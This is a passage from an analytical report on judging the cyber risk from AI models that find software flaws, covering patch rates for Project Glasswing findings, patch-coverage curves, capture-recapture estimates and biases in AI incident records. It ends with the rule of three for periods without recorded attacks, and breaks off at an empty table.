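The 629 is therefore probably closer to the number of fixes that exist. Either figure is small next to 5,087.

### Why maintainers have patched so few

On 22 May 2026 maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws (6.1 percent), according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026). By November that share had roughly doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a patch had risen from 1,499 to 4,458. The same data can therefore support a claim of progress or of failure, depending on whether one quotes the percentage or the backlog.

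Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), gave three reasons for the low number of patches. It was early in the 90 days that maintainers normally get before a flaw becomes public. Some maintainers patch a flaw without announcing it, so Anthropic has to scan for the fix and probably misses some. The reports were also adding to the work of maintainers who already had too much, and several had asked Anthropic to slow down.

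The 90-day window is now a weaker explanation for the unpatched flaws, because it closed by 20 August for every flaw reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches were for those 1,596 flaws, only 39 percent of the flaws would have had a patch by November, unless Anthropic has since removed many of them as duplicates. Patches missing from the count may explain some of the shortfall, but Anthropic doesn't estimate how many there are.

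The best-supported reason for slow patching is that volunteer maintainers are overloaded. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, a volunteer working on one patch has to understand the cause of the flaw, design a repair that doesn't break anything else, test it on several platforms and warn the people who build on the software. Organisations with paid staff and control over their own code move faster. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws found with Mythos Preview in a single version of its Firefox browser. Customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic product for scanning a company's own code, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says they were faster largely because they didn't have to go through volunteers.

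Anthropic's own process is also slow. The outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers by that route. Some of the rest are duplicates or already known, but Anthropic says that many are real and that it lacks the capacity to report them.

Garrity calls the result "a staggering failure" and has some evidence for doubting that the findings are as good as Anthropic claims. Of 34 reports to curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, its maintainers decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. These reports came from Anthropic's OSS Scanner, which leaves the checking to maintainers, so they don't contradict the 94.2 percent that outside firms confirmed. But that percentage overstates how useful the findings are, because it includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers are unlikely ever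 to fix, such as those in code nobody can reach. In September, Garrity compared severity ratings for findings that both Claude and a maintainer had assessed. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3 percent.

If Garrity is right that many reported flaws are trivial, a low patch rate is less alarming, but the discovery figures are also less impressive. The security writer Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that outsiders can't settle such questions while Anthropic withholds the details. Anthropic replies that publishing details of unpatched flaws would help attackers. That is a good reason for secrecy, but it leaves everyone else relying on Anthropic's summary. An auditor with confidential access to a random sample of the findings could check them without publishing anything.

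The partners' results are even harder to judge. They found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) reports more than 9,300 patches released so far and says the figures come from only 33 organisations. The patches equal about 7 percent of the flaws, but this isn't a patch rate because fewer than half of the partners in the survey disclosed how many flaws they had patched, as Todd points out in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. The 9,300 leaves out the other partners' fixes, while the 129,000 includes their flaws.

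### Patch coverage as a curve

Even a perfect count of upstream patches would not show how many users are protected. The cryptography library wolfSSL runs on billions of devices. Mythos Preview found a flaw in it that would have let an attacker forge the certificate that proves a website belongs to a bank, and the maintainers fixed it. Any manufacturer that built the library into a router now has to release new firmware, and the router's owner has to install it. The dashboard counts the fix as one patch regardless of how many devices receive it.

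Patch coverage is the share of affected systems on which the fix is installed. It changes daily, so statisticians describe it with a survival curve, S(t), which gives the share of affected systems that still lack the fix t days after its release. Coverage on day t is 1 − S(t), and the median time to patch is the day S(t) falls to one half.

The telecoms company Verizon drew such a curve in its *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report*, using the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, the US cybersecurity agency CISA's list of flaws that attackers have already used. Half the flaws were still open 55 days after a patch became available, and about 8 percent were still open after a year. If organisations patched at a steady rate with a median of 55 days, only 1 percent would be open after a year. The curve has a long tail of forgotten machines, products whose makers no longer issue updates,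 and equipment that owners can't easily switch off. The Cloud Security Alliance notes that operators of industrial control systems and medical devices go quarters or years between updates.

A median can hide this tail, and a badly calculated average can hide most of the curve. Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks on average to patch. At that point maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported. If the average covers only those 75, it describes the quickest repairs and leaves out the 455 flaws still unpatched. A survival curve avoids this mistake by including each unpatched flaw for as long as it has been observed.

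Estimates of the median time to fix a flaw vary widely. Bitsight, a company that scans the internet for insecure systems, reported in 2024 that organisations took a median of 174 days to fix flaws on CISA's list and 621 days to fix others. The credit-rating company Moody's put the typical time for exploited flaws at three months, according to a headline in Infosecurity Magazine in October 2026. Verizon's 55 days came from scans inside organisations that already check their systems for flaws, so they are probably more careful than most. Attackers have exploited very few of Glasswing's findings, so most are in the unlisted group, which Bitsight found organisations take longer to fix.

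#### Which systems have the patch

Average coverage also misleads if the systems that attackers can reach are the ones without the patch. Take an invented company with 10,000 servers. It has patched 95 percent of the 9,000 on its internal network but only 40 percent of the 1,000 that face the internet, where updates interrupt customers. Coverage by simple count is 89.5 percent. Suppose that nine in ten attacks hit the internet-facing servers. Weighting each group by its share of attacks gives

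0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 95% = 45.5%

so an attack has a 54.5 percent chance of meeting an unpatched server, five times the 10.5 percent that the simple count implies. The weighted figure is the one that belongs in the formula for expected harm. To calculate it, an analyst needs to know which systems attackers try, and the answer may change once more people have the model.

AI discovery of flaws also produces many patches at once. In May, Anthropic reported that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks, which makes security equipment, had over five times as many patches as usual. If a system needs 20 patches and each independently has a 95 percent chance of being installed, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. The true figure is lower because a system that lacks one patch often lacks others, so the missing patches are concentrated on fewer machines. Still, a large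 share of systems can be missing at least one patch even when each patch is installed on 95 percent of them.

### Time to patch against time to exploitation

A patch has to be installed before attackers exploit the flaw. The Cloud Security Alliance cites a fall in the median time from a flaw's disclosure to a working attack, from 771 days in 2018 to single-digit hours in recent years. Part of this fall may come from how the median is calculated. If analysts group flaws by year of disclosure, a flaw from 2018 has had eight years to be exploited for the first time, while a flaw from this spring has had a few months. Slow attacks on recent flaws haven't happened yet, so only the quick ones enter the median.

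The Alliance also writes that attackers exploit 28.3 percent of all catalogued flaws within 24 hours. This can't be right, because attackers ever exploit only about 1 percent of flaws. In VulnCheck's report on the first half of 2026, which Todd cites, 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI were confirmed as exploited, about the same rate as for flaws in general. The 28.3 percent matches a figure VulnCheck published for early 2025, but that was a share of the flaws already known to be exploited.

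Attackers therefore use few flaws, but often quickly. Verizon's 2024 report put the median time before mass exploitation of flaws on CISA's list at five days. On these figures, organisations would have to patch about eleven times faster for half of them to be safe by then. A 2021 CISA directive set a slower target, generally giving US federal agencies two weeks to fix newer flaws on the list. When attackers find a flaw before its maintainer does, they can attack before a patch exists, so faster patching would not stop the first attacks.

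Patch data can also supply the defenders' deployment time in Commey's head-start formula. At most 39 percent of the flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May had a patch 164 days later, subject to the caveat about duplicates. If patches arrive at a constant rate, they take at least 11 months on average. The chance of a head start on a given flaw is at most 47 percent, using a one-year window and Commey's assumption that adversaries need 1.05 years. This calculation allows no time for users to install the patch.

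### How many flaws remain

Patching known flaws makes a program much safer only if few unknown ones are left. Capture–recapture, a method biologists use to count fish in a lake, can also be used to estimate how many flaws are still unknown. The biologists catch some fish, mark them, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a later catch.

Suppose team A searches a program and finds 300 flaws. Team B searches it separately and finds 200, of which 60 are also on A's list. Team A has therefore found 30 percent of B's flaws. If A was equally likely to find every flaw in the program, its 300 are also about 30 percent of the total, so there are about 1,000. In general,

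**N = n₁ × n₂ / m**

where N is the estimated total, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers that each team found, and m is the number they have in common. The two teams found 440 different flaws between them (300 + 200 − 60), so about 560 remain.

The estimate assumes that the searches are independent, but searches for flaws seldom are, because both teams tend to find the easy ones. Suppose the program has 1,000 flaws, of which 400 are easy and 600 are hard. Team A finds 60 percent of the easy flaws and 10 percent of the hard ones, which gives 300 as before. Team B finds 40 percent of the easy flaws and about 7 percent of the hard ones, which gives about 200. Both teams find about 100 of the same flaws, almost all of them easy, so the formula gives 300 × 200 / 100 = 600. The teams have found 400 different flaws, so they would conclude that 200 remain when 600 actually do.

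Two searches by the same AI model, or by models with similar training, would probably overlap even more, so a small estimate from them is weak evidence that a program is nearly free of flaws. The estimate can also be far too high. If one team examines the networking code and the other the graphics code, for example, they will find almost none of the same flaws.

#### Rediscovery by other people

Two studies estimate the overlap from records of rediscovery, in which someone finds a flaw that someone else has already found. *Taking Stock* (Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, 2017) examined more than 4,300 flaws in widely used software and estimated that 15 to 20 percent were found independently at least twice within a year. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, RAND, 2017) examined more than 200 attack tools from a private stockpile, built for flaws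 unknown to the software's makers. It estimated that outsiders discover and disclose about 5.7 percent of such flaws in a year, and that a flaw stays unknown to the public for 6.9 years on average.

Much of the difference comes from the samples. Herr and colleagues used flaws that people had reported to software makers, which many researchers were looking for at the time. The stockpile held flaws that skilled specialists had found and kept secret, and a flaw stays there only while nobody else publishes it. Both studies predate AI models that search code well for flaws.

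Rediscovery seems to be getting more common. From 1 January 2027, Anthropic will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them instead of 90, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). Anthropic says it is making the change because a flaw found by one model is increasingly likely to be found by another. Garrity counted 18 Glasswing findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, and describes an OpenSSL flaw that the security company AISLE found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it.

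He also treats the ledger's duplicates, which rose from two in September to more than 1,650 in November, as a sign that outsiders are finding the same flaws, but Anthropic defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of its own findings. It withdraws findings that match an issue someone else already knew about. The duplicates mostly show that Anthropic's models find the same flaws repeatedly and that matching reports to flaws is hard. An error in matching would directly affect m in the formula.

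When defenders and attackers find the same flaws more often, defenders' patches remove more of the flaws that attackers hold or would find. If defenders close 30 percent of all flaws at random, an attacker who holds ten will still have seven on average. Even closing 90 percent gives only a 35 percent chance of closing all ten. But attackers may need to combine several flaws to take over a system. If an attack needs three particular flaws, closing 30 percent of all flaws at random gives a 66 percent chance of closing at least one of the three, which is enough to stop the attack.

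#### Flaws that a given model can find

For a decision about a capability threshold, the total number of flaws matters less than the number the model in question could find. The overlap that spoils the estimate of N is useful here, because attackers who get the same model that defenders have used will tend to find flaws that defenders have already patched. The natural test is to run the model again on the patched code. If repeated searches by people with plenty of computing power and good tools find almost nothing new, the model's release adds little danger for that program once users have installed the patches.

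Mozilla's results show how little a test with one model can reveal about what a better model would find. Its team found fewer than 30 flaws in Firefox 148 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, then found and fixed 271 in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview. If Opus 4.6 had stopped finding flaws in Firefox, it would have been reasonable to conclude that few remained that Opus 4.6 could find, but not that the browser was nearly free of them.

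Attackers who can download and retrain a model may also get more out of it than defenders did, and programmers keep adding code. *Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) measured the effect of age on the security-focused operating system OpenBSD over seven and a half years, and found that 62 percent of the reported flaws had been there at the start. People reported these old flaws less and less often, which suggests that the supply was running down, but their median lifetime was at least 2.6 years. Even that may be too hopeful, because in 2026 Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw that had been in OpenBSD for most of the study period.

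OpenBSD's developers are unusually careful and change their code slowly. A fast-growing program may gain flaws as quickly as its maintainers remove them, so a second search would need to cover the new code too.

### Defences that don't wait for a patch

Removing code that is needlessly exposed to attackers can protect against flaws that nobody has found yet. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes how Anthropic used Claude to look for such code in 25 open-source projects. In OpenSSH, a standard tool for logging in to remote computers, a stranger could reach 4,500 lines of experimental code before the program checked whether the feature was switched on. The maintainers' new version put about 20 percent of the program's code out of reach of anyone who hasn't logged in. This reduces the risk from every unknown flaw in that code, so nobody needs to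 estimate how many there are. As with a patch, though, the change protects only computers on which the new version is installed.

Network operators can also require multi-factor authentication, which asks for something besides a password, such as a code from a phone, or divide a network so that a break-in on one machine doesn't spread. For each of these defences, evaluators need to measure adoption (how many systems have it) and effect (how much it lowers the chance of a successful attack where it is present).

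It is easy to overstate how widely a defence has been adopted. In February 2024, criminals broke into Change Healthcare, an American company that processes medical payments, through a remote-access portal that had no multi-factor authentication. The chief executive of its parent company, UnitedHealth, later told Congress that company policy required multi-factor authentication on such systems. UnitedHealth could truthfully have answered in a survey that it required this protection, but a scan of every external login page would have found the gap.

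Showing that a defence works requires a comparison. In *How Effective Is Multifactor Authentication at Deterring Cyberattacks?*, Lucas Meyer and colleagues (2023) at Microsoft compared business accounts with and without multi-factor authentication and estimated that it cut the risk of compromise by 99.2 percent. Some of that reduction may have come from customers who switch on the feature being more careful in other ways, and attackers have since adopted tools that relay the victim's login code to the real site. Multi-factor authentication also can't stop someone who gets in without logging in. Anthropic's list of published Glasswing flaws includes one in the messaging program Rocket.Chat that let an attacker bypass the login and gain administrator rights. Wider use of multi-factor authentication is therefore good evidence of protection against stolen passwords but almost none of protection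 against this type of flaw.

Payment checks are the equivalent defence against cloned voices, and they depend on people as well as equipment. Suppose that 95 percent of banks have a call-back rule for large transfers, staff follow it 60 percent of the time, and a call-back stops 90 percent of the frauds on which it is made. If fraudsters try all banks equally, the rule stops 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.9, or 51 percent, of attempts. A regulator who counted only the banks with a rule might think the job nearly done. Getting the last 5 percent of banks to adopt the rule would raise the share of frauds stopped to 54 percent, while getting staff at the banks that already have it to follow it 90 percent of the time would raise it to 77 percent.

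## How incident records are filtered before anyone counts them

One way to check whether a call-back rule stops the share of frauds it should is to count the frauds that got through. That count would come from incident records, the cases that police, journalists, companies and researchers have written down. These records include only cases that people noticed, connected with AI and chose to report, so the list's length can change while the number of attacks stays the same. Even so, people who want a higher threshold can cite how short the list is, and their opponents can cite how fast it is growing.

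### How a case enters each record

The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue that the machine-learning researcher Sean McGregor began building in 2018. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article. Human editors review the reports and group those about the same event into one numbered incident. The database held 6,173 reports in May 2026 (McGregor, 2026, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*). By the end of July the newest incident was number 1618.

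The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses software for most of the filtering in its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the steps. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related groups into incidents, in which harm occurred; hazards, in which harm could plausibly have followed; and unrelated events. The monitor adds articles to an event for four days, and later coverage is likely to appear as a separate event.

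The OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards had about 17,629 entries in mid-September 2026, though a listing on the OECD site from the same few days gave 17,048. Staff are re-annotating entries from before November 2024, which may explain the difference. Some entries involve no harm, such as one from that September about a warning from China's minister of state security. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) kept only the monitor's entries in which AI had contributed to actual harm, and merged duplicates between the monitor and two hand-edited catalogues. That left 6,129 incidents from the monitor and 2,872 from the other two, going back to 2016.

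The AI Incident Tracker at MIT takes its cases from the AI Incident Database, so it can't include an incident that the database lacks. It uses a language model to label each incident by cause, type of harm and severity. Of the 426 incidents it categorizes as malicious use, 329 involved fraud, scams or targeted manipulation (MIT AI Risk Repository, *AI Incident Tracker*). *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites an MIT count of 370 incidents in 2025, of which 211 involved malicious actors.

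Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish reports on people who misuse their models. Each company's monitoring flags suspicious activity, investigators trace the accounts, and the company bans them and chooses which cases to describe. In November 2025 Anthropic described a group, which it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state, that had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. Google's threat-intelligence team covers misuse of Gemini and malware it finds elsewhere. Because these reports describe only selected cases, the number of cases in them doesn't show how much misuse the companies found.

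CISA adds a flaw to its catalogue of exploited flaws when it has reliable evidence that attackers have exploited it and a clear remedy exists. The catalogue had about 1,480 entries at the end of 2025. VulnCheck keeps a broader list. Both lists record that somebody exploited a flaw, but not whether the attacker used AI to find or exploit it.

One entry can also cover far more than another. Incident 1482 in the AI Incident Database is a $13,000 extortion attempt using an apparently cloned voice of a Washington man's daughter, while Incident 1486 is a scam network that reportedly operated across 15,500 web domains. The term "AI incident" still had no agreed definition in July 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

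### The filter as a formula

All of these records except the lists of exploited flaws pass through the same filter:

**recorded incidents = true incidents × share detected × share where AI's role is recognised × share reported**

The share detected is the average detection probability, the chance that someone notices an attack or failure. Recognition means someone also works out that AI played a part. Reporting means the case then reaches a record that an analyst can read. Each share applies only to the cases that got past the previous stage.

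Suppose that the number of AI-assisted break-ins doubles in a hypothetical year. Victims notice and report them at the same rate as before, but the attackers' tools leave fewer traces, so investigators recognise AI's role in half as large a share of cases. The recorded number of AI-assisted break-ins would then stay the same.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True incidents | 1,000 | 2,000 |
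| Detected | 500 (50%) | 1,000 (50%) |
| AI's role recognised | 200 (40%) | 200 (20%) |
| Reported, and so recorded | 50 (25%) | 50 (25%) |

The record contains 50 incidents both times. Every entry is accurate, but an official would be wrong to read the unchanged total as evidence that defences were still working.

To follow a trend, an analyst needs to know only how the three shares have changed, not how large they are. The growth factor for recorded incidents is the growth factor for actual incidents multiplied by those for the three shares. Here that is 2 × 1 × 0.5 × 1 = 1, so the record stayed flat while incidents doubled. If all three shares had stayed constant, the record would have doubled too, however few cases it contained. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares trends between two periods, since a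 stable bias cancels out. This approach is sound when the shares are stable, but a threshold comes up for review after models have become cheaper and attackers' tools have improved, and both changes probably alter the shares.

If the analyst doesn't know how the shares have changed, the range of possible trends is wide. In the same example, suppose the detected and reported shares are known, but the recognized share could have been anywhere from 10 to 40 percent in either year. Fifty recorded incidents could then represent between 1,000 and 4,000 real ones, so true incidents might have fallen by three-quarters between the two years or quadrupled. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) applies a method from the economist Charles Manski to the same problem. The range of trends that fit the data widens as the unreported share grows.

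Incident records can also overstate how fast a harm is growing. Mengesha and colleagues looked for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged a US user to self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and twelve for 2025, a sixfold rise. They then used OpenAI's published figures and data on chatbot use to estimate that the true number of such conversations rose by about two-thirds, from about 2.4 million to 4 million. Conversations in which users sought support about self-harm roughly tripled, so on this estimate a harmful reply became less likely. The estimate is rough because it applies OpenAI's rates to every other company's chatbots, and the researchers gave only 59 percent weight to the conclusion that harm per conversation had fallen while use grew.

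Mengesha and colleagues' method works less well for crime, where most failed attempts go unrecorded. They could not classify the trend for cyberattacks or deepfake scams, and they could classify voice-clone fraud only by dividing it by a broad population rather than by the number of people fraudsters had called.

### Which way each distortion pushes the count

Some victims never report an attack, so incident records undercount attacks. Investigators can measure the gap when they obtain the attackers' own records. The FBI secretly gained access to the Hive ransomware gang's network in 2022 and could compare the gang's victims with those who had contacted law enforcement. Only about 20 percent had done so, the FBI's director said in January 2023.

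Companies whose AI systems cause harm also have reasons to keep quiet. McGregor (2026) explains in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that a written account of what went wrong can become evidence in a lawsuit, which discourages the people who best understand a failure from documenting it. Allmendinger and colleagues examined 1,901 incidents involving companies that file reports with the US securities regulator and found that the companies themselves had reported fewer than 2 percent.

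**Press attention** can raise or lower the count. Booth (2026) reported in *TIME* that incidents recorded in the AI Incident Database rose 50 percent a year from 2022 to 2024. Journalists wrote far more about AI over a similar period, and the OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Editors may also stop covering a type of harm once it becomes routine. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, describes both biases in the AI Incident Database and suggests that growing under-reporting is probably much the larger.

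A news story can also create the impression of new evidence. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, recount how a post on the AI Incident Database's blog called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, the *Guardian* reported that a study had found such fraud on an industrial scale. Abraham and colleagues describe the post as informal and doubt that it was a study. News-based monitors could then pick up other articles about the *Guardian* story.

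**The editors' choice of what to search** has a similar effect. The AI Incident Database gained 108 incidents in the three months to January 2026 and 109 in the next three, according to the February and May roundups by Atherton, who edits the database. It then gained 148 between May and July, a rise of 36 percent. Atherton says in *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) that clusters among the new incidents partly reflect what he researched and don't measure how often harms occurred. He had noticed local reports of manipulated election videos in Kosovo and worked backwards through the country's press, and at least 15 of the 148 new incidents concern Kosovo. The batch also includes a wrongful arrest from 2021. Because editors add old incidents like this one, the count for any past year can keep rising, as Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*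 (2025) warns.

Laboratories see only their own users. If Anthropic bans a criminal who then moves to another company's model, Anthropic's count falls even though the total harm may not have fallen. A company's count can also rise because it has hired more investigators, a bias that *Underwriting the Agent Economy* identifies in the disclosures of OpenAI and Anthropic. Those disclosures also include attacks that the company stopped, which are useful evidence about attempts, but counting them with successful attacks would overstate the harm.

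**Nobody logs most use of open-weight models.** When a model runs on a criminal's own computer, its developer receives no record of the prompts. In an invented example, misuse grows from 1,000 attempts a year to 1,500, while the proportion that relies on downloaded models rises from 30 to 60 percent. Attempts on hosted services therefore fall from 700 to 600. Even if the hosting companies caught and published every one, their reports would show a 14 percent fall when misuse had grown by half. If a restriction is pointless because free models can already do the same thing, as some people argue, then the laboratories' records are also a poor guide to the harm.

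**Better tools hide AI's role.** Fraud victims who can't tell that a voice is cloned won't mention AI in their complaints. Malware that sends requests to an AI service while it runs contains evidence that it uses AI, and Google's researchers have found several such programs. But if an attacker asks a model to write the code and then copies it into an ordinary program, an investigator may find no trace of the model. Records therefore tend to include the clumsier or more experimental uses of AI. As attackers become more skilled, the share of AI-enabled incidents that are recognised is likely to fall, and the count will understate their growth.

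### The two exploited flaws among 442

A count published by VulnCheck looks much more like a direct test of whether AI discovery of flaws is dangerous. Patrick Garrity searched the public catalogue of software flaws, security advisories, changes to the Linux kernel and Anthropic's ledger for flaws attributable to Anthropic. By 9 November 2026 he had found 442, about 0.5 percent of the 93,450 flaws published that year. Two of the 442, or 0.45 percent, were on VulnCheck's list of flaws known to be exploited.

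Garrity takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated, since attackers seem to have little use for what Anthropic's models find. The maintainers' low severity ratings in the previous section also support this view. If many of the 442 are trivial, releasing the model would give attackers many findings they'd ignore.

However, attackers exploit only about 1 percent of all flaws, so we'd expect about 4.4 of the 442 to be on the list, and there is nearly a one in five chance of seeing two or fewer. A 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.05 to 1.6 percent, which includes the 1.3 percent that VulnCheck reported for all AI-discovered flaws in the first half of 2026. So the figure gives little reason to think that Anthropic's findings are less useful to attackers than other flaws. It does make a very high rate unlikely, because if attackers had exploited 5 percent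 of these flaws and VulnCheck had caught every case, the list would include about 22 of them.

The rate may also be low because defenders patched the flaws in time. Anthropic tells the maintainer before the public, so a flaw found this way should usually have a patch by the time attackers read about it. If so, the low rate shows that early access worked, but it is weak evidence of what would have happened if attackers had got the model at the same time as defenders. Some of the flaws are also recent, and attackers may still use them.

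A low count might also mean that defenders haven't noticed the attacks. A flaw appears on the list only after someone detects an attack, identifies the flaw and makes it known. Defenders will probably notice a criminal gang that attacks thousands of companies, but they may not notice an intelligence service that uses a flaw against three targets.

The largest problem with the sample is that all 442 flaws are ones that Anthropic or its users found, disclosed and got credit for. A criminal who finds a flaw with an AI model won't report it, and if someone later catches the attack, the public record will credit the investigator or nobody. The count therefore leaves out the flaws that attackers find first, which would matter most if the restriction ended. It also leaves out the thousands of findings that Anthropic has kept confidential because they have no patch. The 2-of-442 figure is decent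 evidence that coordinated disclosure hasn't led to a wave of attacks so far, but it doesn't measure the harm from unrestricted access.

A more useful count would cover flaws that attackers exploited before the maintainer knew about them, and would include investigators' findings on how the attackers found each one. Investigators would still have trouble determining this, because an exploit seldom shows how its author found the flaw.

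### What compulsory reporting could repair

Reporting duties act mainly on the last share in the formula. They work best where the other two shares are already high, as they are for self-driving cars in California, because a crash is hard to overlook and everybody involved knows that the car could drive itself. Every company testing these cars on public roads there must report its collisions, and the state also collects the miles driven, so researchers can calculate a rate. Abraham and colleagues found only 75 self-driving incidents worldwide in the AI Incident Database between July 2014 and February 2025. California alone had received more than 700 collision reports by then. Many of those were scrapes that no newspaper would cover, so the press had not necessarily missed nine in ten serious crashes.

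Cloned voices and break-ins are different, because victims may not know that AI was involved or even that an attack took place. Suppose a law in the invented example raises the reported share from 25 to 90 percent in both years. The record then shows 180 incidents in each year, and the doubling stays hidden. If the law instead takes effect between two years in which nothing else changes, the record jumps from 50 to 180 with no increase in harm. Analysts therefore need to mark a break in the series at the date of the law, or collect both the old and new counts for a period.

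Three laws bear on AI incidents, and each covers a different group of cases.

- **US critical infrastructure.** A 2022 act, known as CIRCIA, requires operators in sectors such as energy, health and finance to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. The duty begins only once CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA's 2024 proposal covered about 316,000 organisations. The agency missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule and moved its target to May 2026, so even on that timetable the rule could have produced only a few months of reports by November. The proposal asks which flaws and methods the attackers used, but doesn't single out AI.
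- **The EU AI Act.** Providers of high-risk AI systems must report serious incidents to national authorities, and providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report them to the EU's AI Office. The EU has since postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the authorities have no mandate to combine the reports or publish them, and that the definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would call serious.
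- **California's SB 53.** This law covers a handful of frontier developers and only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control over a model. Mengesha and colleagues note that it doesn't require public disclosure. New York's similar RAISE Act applies from 2027.

None of the three reporting requirements would cover a $13,000 voice-cloning fraud as an AI incident. The fraudster won't report it, the loss is far too small for SB 53, and a stand-alone voice model is unlikely to fall under the EU duties. CIRCIA is the most relevant to software flaws and could greatly improve the count of break-ins at power companies and hospitals. To show whether AI was involved, CISA would also need investigators to record what evidence of AI they looked for, since a finding of "no sign of AI" means little if nobody checked.

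Reports of failed attacks would help officials distinguish how often attacks are attempted from how likely they are to succeed. Aviation has a confidential system for reporting near misses, where people describe errors that did not lead to an accident. McGregor argues that such systems work because people expect the reports to be used to prevent a recurrence, not to punish anyone. He advises governments to start with incidents in which an AI system's security failed, since companies already share security data and face less legal risk from it. A bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, H.R. 9333, would define types of AI incident and set a path to federal reporting, beginning with voluntary steps. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, propose combining compulsory and voluntary reports with reports from the public, so that incidents can come to light even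 when a company doesn't report them.

A duty to report can also produce uninformative reports. Allmendinger and colleagues note that American companies' warnings about cyber risk used to be associated with later breaches. That link weakened after the securities regulator issued guidance in 2011, because companies began to include such warnings regardless of their exposure. If a regulator penalises late incident reports but not empty ones, companies will probably submit many vague ones too.

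### Who gains from a high or a low count

Companies can lower the number of recorded incidents without falsifying anything. Once a government announces that it will raise a threshold if recorded incidents stay low, companies that want to sell the model have a reason to keep them low. Finke, who studies conditions for relaxing an international limit on AI development, expects companies with a stake in the outcome to work towards meeting the condition whatever its purpose. A company can monitor fewer accounts, settle with victims on confidential terms, or file a harmful event as a user complaint. McGregor calls such complaints and bug reports "incident analogues" and considers them a useful source of safety information, but events filed this way won't appear in a public count of incidents.

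Other parties gain from a high count. Firms that sell fraud detection can charge more when the threat looks worse, and a company with a restricted model may want regulators to see how often criminals misuse a rival's downloadable one. Someone could even cause incidents to keep the limits in place, a weakness that Finke identifies in any rule based on the absence of incidents. Such manipulation is easy when the record contains only a small share of all cases. In the invented example, 50 staged scams with an obvious AI voice, each reported to a journalist, would double the record for a year but add only 5 percent to the 1,000 scams that criminals actually committed.

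VulnCheck sells information about exploited flaws, so it has no obvious commercial reason to report that attackers have used only two of Anthropic's. That makes the low count somewhat more believable, although a sceptical article about a famous project also attracts readers.

A careful company may want honest statistics too. Without them, the public will blame even the most responsible company for harm caused by the least responsible one, McGregor says in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*. To make manipulation harder, a regulator could fix what counts as one incident before the reporting period starts and have an outside auditor sample the cases that companies put in other categories. An auditor who found 30 misfiled incidents in a random tenth of a company's complaints would estimate that about 300 were missing from the record. The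 audit would still miss harm that nobody had complained about.

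## What a period without incidents proves

Fraud and break-ins happen often enough for analysts to debate trends. For the most serious harms, such as an AI-assisted biological attack or an attack that cuts off a region's electricity, there may be one recorded case or none. Someone who wants a higher threshold can cite the absence of cases as proof that the defences work, but how much it proves depends on how long people have been watching and how likely they were to notice an attack.

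### The rule of three

Suppose that attacks of some kind occur at random, at an average rate of λ a year. The chance that T years pass without one is e^(−λT). By convention, statisticians reject a rate if it would have produced the observed record less than 5 percent of the time. Setting e^(−λT) equal to 0.05 gives λT ≈ 3, so the highest rate that a record without attacks can't rule out is

**λ = 3 / T**

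When no attacks occur over a period, the 95 percent upper limit on the yearly rate is about three divided by the number of years, which statisticians call the rule of three. After two years without an attack, the limit is about 1.5 attacks a year. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but an official needs other evidence to claim that.

This version assumes that every attack comes to light. If an attack has only a probability d of getting through the filter of detection, recognition and reporting, recorded attacks arrive at a rate of dλ, and the limit rises to

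**λ = 3 / (d × T)**

If d is 0.25, two years without a recorded incident are consistent with up to six attacks a year. At that rate we'd expect 12 attacks in the two years and three of them to be recorded, and the chance of recording none would be 5 percent. The table gives the upper limit, in attacks per year, for other combinations of d and length of time without a recorded incident.

| Years without a recorded attack | Every attack recorded | One in four recorded | One in twenty recorded |
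|---|---|---|---|
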